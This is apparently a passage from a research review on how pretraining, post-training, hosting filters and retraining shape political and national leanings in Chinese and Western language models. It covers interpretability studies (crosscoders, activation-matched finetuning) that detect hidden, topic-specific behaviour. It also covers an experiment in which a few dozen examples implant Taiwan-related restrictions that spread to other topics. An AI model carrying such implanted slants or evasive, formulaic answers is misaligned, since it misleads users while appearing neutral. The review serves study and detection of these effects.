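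Post-training moved six of the seven families, all except Yi, in their developer's direction, towards China for Chinese developers and away from it for Western ones. Only Qwen ended up strongly pro-China. Baichuan's final score is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and GLM's and Yi's are below zero. Still, every Chinese model scored higher than every Western one after post-training, which was not true of the base models. The gap between Yi and Llama was only 0.24.

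Seven families are too few for a firm conclusion. Seven tosses of a fair coin produce a split of six to one or more in 16 of 128 cases, so the count alone gives p = 0.125. Bladon and Bent also ran a test that takes the size of each change into account. Counted as positive when they go in the developer's direction, the seven changes average 1.16, with a standard deviation of about 1.10:

$$t = \frac{1.16}{1.10/\sqrt{7}} \approx 2.8$$

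This gives p = 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But two of the larger changes come from GLM and Mistral, whose scores are the least reliable. Without those two families, the same test gives p ≈ 0.17.

Six of the seven base models treated the eight countries fairly equally, with standard deviations between countries of 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points. The exception was GLM's, at 19.9 points. Post-training reduced GLM's standard deviation to 3.8 points but increased it in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's published base model had already been trained on assistant-style text, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

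Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score compares two answers that it would almost never write. After post-training, the combined probability was still only 0.09 in English, but about 0.6 in French and Chinese. Mistral also disfavoured France in English (−1.46) but favoured it in French (+0.45), and some of that difference may come from its answering with a letter more often in French.

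Post-training appeared to move Yi away from China when the researchers supplied the opening bracket that the post-trained model often puts at the start of its answer. Before this correction, the bracket had made the shift look as if it were towards China. The correction weakened the researchers' own case, which is a reason to trust it.

Qwen's preference held up better. It was as strong in procedural disputes about trade or maritime boundaries as in politically charged ones about sovereignty or nuclear programmes. It was much stronger against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78). Among invented countries, Qwen most favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and least favoured the English-sounding "Bretherland". The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, so Qwen cannot simply have been repeating answers it had learned on those subjects.

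However, the 18 to 1 odds apply when Qwen chooses between two letters immediately. When it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, its score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. The letters it then wrote showed almost no net preference for either country, because it tended to pick "B" whichever country it stood for. Telling Qwen to be neutral also cut its score by more than half on the question about which country was more justified.

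### American political questions

Aldahoul and colleagues made a similar comparison with their survey questions for American voters. They tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and Abu Dhabi's Falcon 3. Each version answered every question five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. The researchers then placed the models on the same scale as the human respondents, where strong Democrats average −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2 on the 2022 questions.

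| Model | Move to the left, 2022 questions | Move to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models were close to people who identify with neither party, except that Llama's was already between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. After post-training, all three models were close to strong Democrats. On the 2022 questions, Qwen moved by nearly half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the post-trained models answered about as consistently as strong partisans do.

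Both studies tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Post-training therefore appears to have moved the same Chinese model towards American Democrats on domestic issues and towards China in international disputes. One explanation is that developers in different countries use much the same aims and data for most of post-training, and that Alibaba added something of its own about China. Neither study can show what Alibaba added or whether it intended the result. Training for another purpose, such as teaching the model what to refuse, could have changed its view of countries as a side effect.

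### What a neutral base model means

A base model may look neutral because the question fails to draw out its leaning. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. In every set of questions, the models picked the first option at least 94.9 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues concluded that these answers could not be read as values and left them out of their analysis. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever answer came first.

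Averaging over both orders cancels the effect of this habit but does not show what the model would prefer without it. A model scores 0 whether it ignores the names of the countries or has no preference between them.

The three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept gave the same answer in both orders of the answer options on more than 85 percent of the questions, so they were not just picking the first option. But a model that answered "Support" to nearly everything would also pass this check, and it would end up near the centre because some proposals are liberal and others conservative.

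Base models can also have strong leanings that change from one prompt to the next. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" by calling it a right. When the opening named the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the model wrote in the foundation's voice. Its average position could be moderate even though many individual answers leaned strongly to one side.

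After post-training, the same model responded to the political openings with balanced overviews. Post-training made its free text more neutral, but Aldahoul and colleagues found that a larger Llama's forced answers moved left. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean found in many studies may come from the format, because a model that must agree or disagree cannot explain both sides. This is probably part of the reason, but Aldahoul and colleagues also collected free answers from other models, and these still leaned liberal overall, though most were neutral.

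A little algebra shows what a comparison before and after post-training can establish. Let $p$ be the leaning a model has from pretraining, $d$ the leaning that post-training adds, and $s$ how strongly the question draws out leanings, which may change from $s_0$ to $s_1$. The measured change is

$$s_1(p+d) - s_0\,p$$

If post-training adds no leaning ($d = 0$), the score can still grow because the model has become better at answering, but only in the direction in which it started. The Western models started slightly below zero on China and ended further below it, so post-training may only have brought out a leaning they already had. The same could be true of Llama on American politics.

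This is a much less likely explanation for Qwen. Its base score was −0.15 with a margin of error of 0.19, so it could have been at most about +0.04. If post-training added no leaning, the question would have to draw out the existing one about 70 times more strongly to reach +2.91. Yet the base model already gave "A" and "B" nearly all of its probability. Bladon and Bent also think post-training created Qwen's preference, though they accept they cannot rule out the other explanation for every family.

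Recent "base" models have probably been trained on chatbot conversations from the web, and developers can also add assistant-style examples towards the end of pretraining. Either would make the base model resemble the finished assistant, so comparing the two would underestimate the effect of post-training.

### Evidence that pretraining matters too

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked at the training text itself. They sampled documents from the data behind Ai2's Olmo 3 and two other open models and had a language model judge each document's stance on eight policy areas, such as migration and the environment. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the stance of the data is

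$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

With 60 documents in favour and 40 against, this comes to 0.2. The researchers then measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They used 72 versions of each prompt and collected 30 answers to each version.

Olmo 3's base model leaned in the same political directions as its post-trained versions, but more weakly. Its stances correlated at 0.91 with those in the last part of its pretraining data. After the model was trained on example answers, its stances correlated at 0.96 with those in that training data. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the link between data and political stance already exists after pretraining. They reworded the questions many times and collected repeated answers, which may have revealed a weak leaning that a shorter test would miss.

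Post-training could have had a larger effect than the small rise from 0.91 to 0.96 suggests. A correlation measures whether two patterns match and ignores their size, so a model that leaned half as far on every issue would get the same figure. The post-training data was also more one-sided than the pretraining data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining collections, compared with 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

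Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose training collections did not overlap, but the pretraining collections still had nearly the same pattern of political stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. Separate samples of the English web resemble each other, so developers can end up with the same slant without downloading the same pages. The collections were mostly in English, so they do not show whether Chinese text has a different slant.

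Bladon and Bent's own figures also suggest that pretraining has some influence on models' views of China. All seven base models scored below zero in English, though Qwen's score was not significantly different from neutral. All seven became more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by an average of 0.32. If language had no effect, all seven would move in the same direction only one time in 64. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, since the models probably share a lot of training text.

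These findings are compatible with Waight and colleagues' experiment, in which adding Chinese state media to a model's pretraining text made its answers more favourable to Beijing. Bladon and Bent examined models as their developers had built them, and found that post-training changed the models' choices far more than the small leanings they already had. Pretraining text can influence a model's answers even if post-training usually influences them more.

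The two studies also used different kinds of questions. Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese politics and let the model write freely, so it could use official phrases it had read. Bladon and Bent used fictional disputes, which gave models little opportunity to repeat such phrases. A model may learn the Chinese government's arguments in pretraining and learn in post-training when to use them.

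### Which part of post-training changes the answers

The early stages of post-training may matter most. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on public datasets and tested them repeatedly during training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting a position, opposing it or staying neutral.

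The models changed most when they learned from example answers. Models trained on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT, became more neutral. The smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed the share of neutral answers but made support for immigration more common. The datasets had the same tendencies, since 72 percent of the sampled WildChat items were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca items were supportive.

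After training on the same WildChat examples, the American Llama and Chinese Qwen base models both took on the neutrality of the OpenAI model that wrote the answers, even though people use the dataset to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them political views. This is a small demonstration of how copied outputs can make models from the two countries agree.

Preference data had much less effect. In two widely used datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in style, so the models could learn little about values from them. Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Some training methods changed the models' positions considerably when used with these pairs, while another hardly changed them. A Chinese developer that paired approved answers about China with unapproved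 ones would have data like these opposed pairs. Standard preference data on other subjects would leave most of the model's other positions unchanged.

Preference data can matter more than this for other values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed Olmo 3 through each stage of training. Values related to safety rose in the model's ranking when it learned from example answers and fell again when it learned from preference data. The last stage, which rewarded the model for checkable results, made little difference.

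Post-training can also exaggerate a slant in its data. Liu and colleagues took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They mixed the two groups' answers in different proportions and trained Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 on the mixtures. When tested on reworded versions of the training questions, the models gave the answers of the group with the larger share of the data even more often than the data did. For example, if 70 percent of the training answers were typical of Democrats, the model would give the typical Democratic answer to more than 70 percent of the questions. The slant also spread to questions the data had not covered, though more weakly.

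A moderate slant in the data that developers share could therefore produce strong agreement between their models. When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration largely disappeared and their answers roughly matched the proportions in the data, so newer models that reason by default may exaggerate less.

Liu and colleagues also used one of their slanted Llama models as a teacher. They report that its preferences passed to student models, including Qwen and OLMo models, through training text that contained no opinion questions. Most earlier experiments found that hidden preferences pass only weakly between model families, so this result makes distillation a somewhat more plausible source of shared values.

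Developers could also push their models in the same direction without sharing any data. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the usual aims of post-training, builds in assumptions that correlate strongly with left-wing or liberal principles. This explanation is more convincing for attitudes to minorities than for questions such as tax rates, where avoiding harm does not clearly favour one side. It also does not explain why Qwen would favour China in a dispute about airspace.

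### Values beyond politics

Outside politics, there is better evidence that differences between base models persist after post-training. Christian and colleagues tracked the gap between their Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, which score words about achievement and relationships differently. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of it took around 100,000 comparisons.

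Reward models built on Qwen favoured words about relationships even more than the Gemma-based ones did, and the gap between Qwen and the two American families remained after 100,000 comparisons. Google's Gemma leans the same way as Qwen, while Meta's Llama is at the opposite end of the range, which makes it harder to attribute Qwen's preference to Chinese collectivism. More generally, shared preference data made the models more alike but did not eliminate their differences.

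The content of later training also affects whether an early value survives. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment that added compassion for animals during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Further training for general helpfulness weakened this value, while training on code preserved it. The same pattern appeared in every language the researchers tested.

If this holds for other values, differences that come from Chinese text are most likely to remain on subjects that post-training rarely covers, such as what adult children owe their parents. Questions about American politics would not reveal them. Researchers could look for these differences in the published base versions of DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which are far larger than the models Bladon and Bent tested. Sentence openings like Tam's would probably work better than multiple-choice questions,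 since base models learn to continue text.

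## Service filters, retrained versions and internal features

A Chinese chatbot may decline to discuss Tiananmen because of a filter on its website, a habit from post-training, or an outlook that affects its answers on many subjects. Only the last of these would be strong evidence that Chinese and American models differ in their overall values. Researchers can partly separate the causes by running the same model on another company's computers, studying versions that other companies have retrained, and examining the numbers a model computes as it reads.

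### The same model on two services

A filter is a separate program that reads the user's question or the model's answer and blocks it or replaces it with a stock sentence. It does not change the model's weights, so a blocked answer shows what the company will not publish, but not what the model would have written.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* compared DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 China-sensitive questions on DeepSeek's own service and on Amazon's cloud. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its average distance from other models' answers. They also had language models score the answers for evasiveness and framing. On both measures, R1 differed clearly from the other models when DeepSeek hosted it, but not when Amazon did.

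The other models were mostly Western, so the result shows that Amazon's version answered much as Western models do, but it does not show that the version was neutral. A filter may have caused the difference, but DeepSeek could also have given its hosted model extra instructions or further training. A similar gap appeared outside China, where Meta's own chatbot departed from other models on questions about Meta while the downloadable Llama 4 did not.

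Some filters are easy to see. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's service, which sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The study counts these errors as censorship, so its results reflect the behaviour of both the service and the model.

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, provide enough detail to estimate how much a visible filter matters. They asked models to write social media posts promoting 50 harmless political claims and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, using four prompts for each claim. These are the shares of responses that promoted the claim:

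| Model | Developer's country | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts to Kimi K3. If a service blocks a share $b$ of the prompts and the model fails to promote the claim in a share $r$ of the rest, the total failure rate is

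$$b + (1-b)\,r$$

For Kimi, $b$ is 0.275 and the total is 0.76, so $r$ is about 0.67. When a prompt got past the filter, Kimi failed to promote the claim about two thirds of the time, compared with 12 percent for harmless claims. If Kimi had written every blocked post, its score would still have been about 52 percent. The visible filter therefore explains less than half of the drop, although Quelle and colleagues cannot rule out further filtering that produces no error message.

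GLM 5.2 wrote nearly all the critical posts it was asked for, so a Chinese developer can offer a model with few such restrictions. But writing a post on request doesn't show that a model agrees with it. A later GLM model was the sixth most pro-China of 25 in the Vals AI test.

### Which earlier findings this weakens

Differences between services mainly weaken findings based on refusals. Reporters Without Borders found that three Chinese chatbots would not discuss Liu Xiaobo, but a filter could have caused each refusal. A filter could also have caused Ernie Bot's refusals in Pan and Xu's study, because Baidu offered Ernie Bot only as a hosted service in 2023. DeepSeek V4 Pro's high refusal rates in several tests may also include blocked answers, depending on which company hosted the model the researchers used.

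Filters are less of a problem for findings about judgements. A filter can block a letter praising Chinese policy but is unlikely to produce one, so it does not easily explain the Chinese models' slant in Lim and Röttger's writing tasks. It cannot explain Qwen 2.5's preference for China in invented disputes, because the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. Where a filter is present, though, it could still distort an average by removing the most critical answers and leaving the favourable ones.

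There is also good evidence that some restrictions are in the weights. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly but three American models did not treat as harmful. They report that R1 restricts its answers even when users download and run it themselves. About 97 percent of its restricted answers were formulaic statements in China's favour, and the rest were refusals.

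Naseh and colleagues chose these prompts because they triggered restrictions, so the prompts cannot show how often R1 restricts its answers in general. The researchers therefore also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 restricted all 30 answers on 66 of the topics.

This seems to conflict with the result for Amazon's version. But the two studies used different questions, and the audit measured average distance from other models rather than counting restricted answers. Amazon may also run the model with different settings. Testing Amazon's version on the *R1dacted* prompts would help settle whether the results really conflict.

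Two other findings support an effect in the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 gave restricted answers to about 13 percent of the same prompts on Microsoft's cloud, where DeepSeek's own filters should not apply. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found official positions on Taiwan in R1's written reasoning, which a filter that only blocks text could not have added. The reasoning included a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately.

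### Japanese models built on Qwen

Models retrained by another company show how firmly these positions are fixed. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) identified 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek, and tested four of the Qwen-based ones along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama.

The 300 questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to match China's content rules. They were about overthrowing the state, harming its security or image, and dividing the country. Ito and Takaguchi asked them in Chinese and counted answers containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

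On average, the Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 percent of the questions, the Japanese models on 11.7 percent and the Llama models on 5.8 percent. Two of the four Japanese models never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11 percent and 35.7 percent of the questions. Those two also repeated official Chinese positions. One called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and the other described the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent.

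The developers had continued the pretraining of all four models on Japanese text, so that step alone does not explain why only two of the models lost these positions. Ito and Takaguchi could not identify what the developers had done differently. Their paper also omits the models' names from the results, so readers cannot compare each model with the Qwen model it started from.

The refusal figures are a rough measure of political training. One question asks how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a model might refuse it because of the false information. Llama 2 13B, which had no Chinese training, refused 21.3 percent of the questions. Counting phrases also misses answers that give official positions without refusing or hedging. The statements about Taiwan and the Uyghurs are therefore stronger evidence of what survived retraining.

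### Western retraining and small amounts of data

The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to discuss the restricted subjects and published the result as R1-1776. In Naseh and colleagues' test, R1-1776 gave none of R1's restricted answers to the 10,030 prompts. It also kept R1's reasoning ability and benchmark performance, so the restrictions do not seem to be closely tied to the model's skills.

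The retraining that produced R1-1776 did not make the answers more accurate. When Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer the same prompts, GPT-4.1 judged R1's answers more accurate than R1-1776's in 58 percent of comparisons. R1 therefore seems to have had much of the relevant knowledge already. Naseh and colleagues did not test whether R1-1776's answers to other moral questions had changed.

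DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, which improved their mathematics and coding. These models gave restricted answers to at most 0.3 percent of the prompts where R1 had done so. They learned R1's skills largely without its restrictions, probably because few of the training examples concerned China.

Adding such restrictions also takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 restricted answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The retrained model gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. The effect also spread to other sensitive topics.

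### Comparing the insides of two models

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Two models' activations are not directly comparable, so researchers train a separate program, called a crosscoder, to learn a common set of features for describing both. Each feature corresponds to a pattern in the activations, ideally one with a recognisable meaning such as "French cooking" or "an apology".

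Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both models the same web pages and chatbot conversations and trained the crosscoder to rebuild each model's activations from a small number of features. Qwen's activations, for example, are approximately

$$x_{\text{Qwen}} \approx \sum_{i \in \text{shared}} f_i\,q_i + \sum_{j \in \text{Qwen only}} f_j\,q_j$$

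where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $q_i$ is its pattern in Qwen. Llama's activations use the same shared features, with Llama's own patterns, plus features reserved for Llama. The researchers set aside 90 percent of the 131,072 features as shared and 5 percent for each model. These percentages are a design choice, so they are not evidence that the models are 90 percent alike.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions among those reserved for Qwen. To test its effect, they strengthened or weakened it to various degrees while the model answered 30 prompts. A Claude model rated the answers for agreement with the Party's positions and for coherence. Strengthening the feature increased agreement and weakening it reduced agreement, while the answers remained coherent. The same test had almost no effect on Llama.

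This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the feature. The feature also seems specific to China. When they strengthened it while Qwen answered questions about other countries, Qwen began writing about the Chinese Communist Party rather than praising those countries' governments. But the test does not show how much the feature affects Qwen's ordinary answers on other subjects.

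Llama had a corresponding feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. The crosscoder found this feature less consistently than the Chinese one, which appeared in every training run.

A second comparison found a similar Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B but not in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. DeepSeek made its model by retraining Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so the model may have kept the feature from Qwen. The two results therefore do not show that two Chinese companies' models developed the feature independently.

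Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether these features come from deliberate training or from the text. They also stress that a feature exclusive to Qwen does not mean Llama lacks the concept. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) also distinguishes recognising a topic from deciding how to respond. All the models it compared detected the same political content internally, but they responded very differently. In a review of 128 Chinese-language answers from four models, Qwen used the Party's framing in 94 percent of its answers and DeepSeek in 78 percent. Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen even when the wording was mild, while whether Microsoft's Phi-4 refused depended on how provocative the question was.

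### Comparing Qwen with its own base model

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for unusual behaviour without searching for a particular feature. Their main comparison involving a Chinese model is between the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5 base model that they trained to reproduce the instruct model's activations. One appendix calls the tested model a base model, but the same appendix and the detailed results describe the instruct model as the target.

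The researchers trained the base model on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. They then gave both models new prompts and added up the remaining differences across layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{matched base}}(x) - h_l^{\text{instruct}}(x) \right\rVert$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ after the model reads prompt $x$. A high score means what the matched model learned from ordinary prompts does not predict how the instruct model processes $x$.

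Of 518 groups of prompts, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had the highest score, 4.4 standard deviations above average. The same procedure with the base and instruct versions of Llama 2 gave that group a below-average score. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how Qwen processes these topics in particular. This fits the shift towards China that Bladon and Bent found in a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size.

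The signal was much weaker than in models where researchers had planted hidden behaviours, and weaker still for DeepSeek, where the only checkpoint the paper identifies is the early deepseek-llm-7b-base. Haselhorst and colleagues call Qwen's sensitivity deliberate in one passage but acknowledge elsewhere that their method cannot establish intent. The more cautious reading is right, because a side effect of post-training that is specific to these topics would look the same as a deliberate one.

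### How far the difference extends

The evidence suggests that Chinese and American models largely share the same values, and that Chinese models also have a fairly narrow set of positions about China. Some of these positions are in the weights, so they remain when the website's filter is removed. Their boundary is also imprecise, since Qwen 2.5 favoured China in disputes over invented incidents, and restrictions on Taiwan spread to other subjects in Naseh and colleagues' experiment.

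Both internal methods are better at finding narrow differences than broad ones. Haselhorst and colleagues train the base model to copy whatever is visible in ordinary prompts, so the score would mostly miss a general change in moral outlook. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model pick out features related to potential harms, such as censorship and discrimination. This search could easily have missed a difference in how Qwen and Llama represent duties to parents.

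The most useful experiment not yet done would be to weaken Qwen's Party feature and then give the model a general moral questionnaire. If only its answers about China changed, that would support the narrow reading. If its answers about obedience or individual rights changed too, the feature would be part of a broader outlook. Comparing R1 with R1-1776 on the same questionnaire would be easier, though any difference could also come from the new material Perplexity used in training.

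Researchers could also compare Chinese and American base models with crosscoders to help show whether the differences begin in pretraining. The internal comparisons here cover models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so the leading models may be organised differently.
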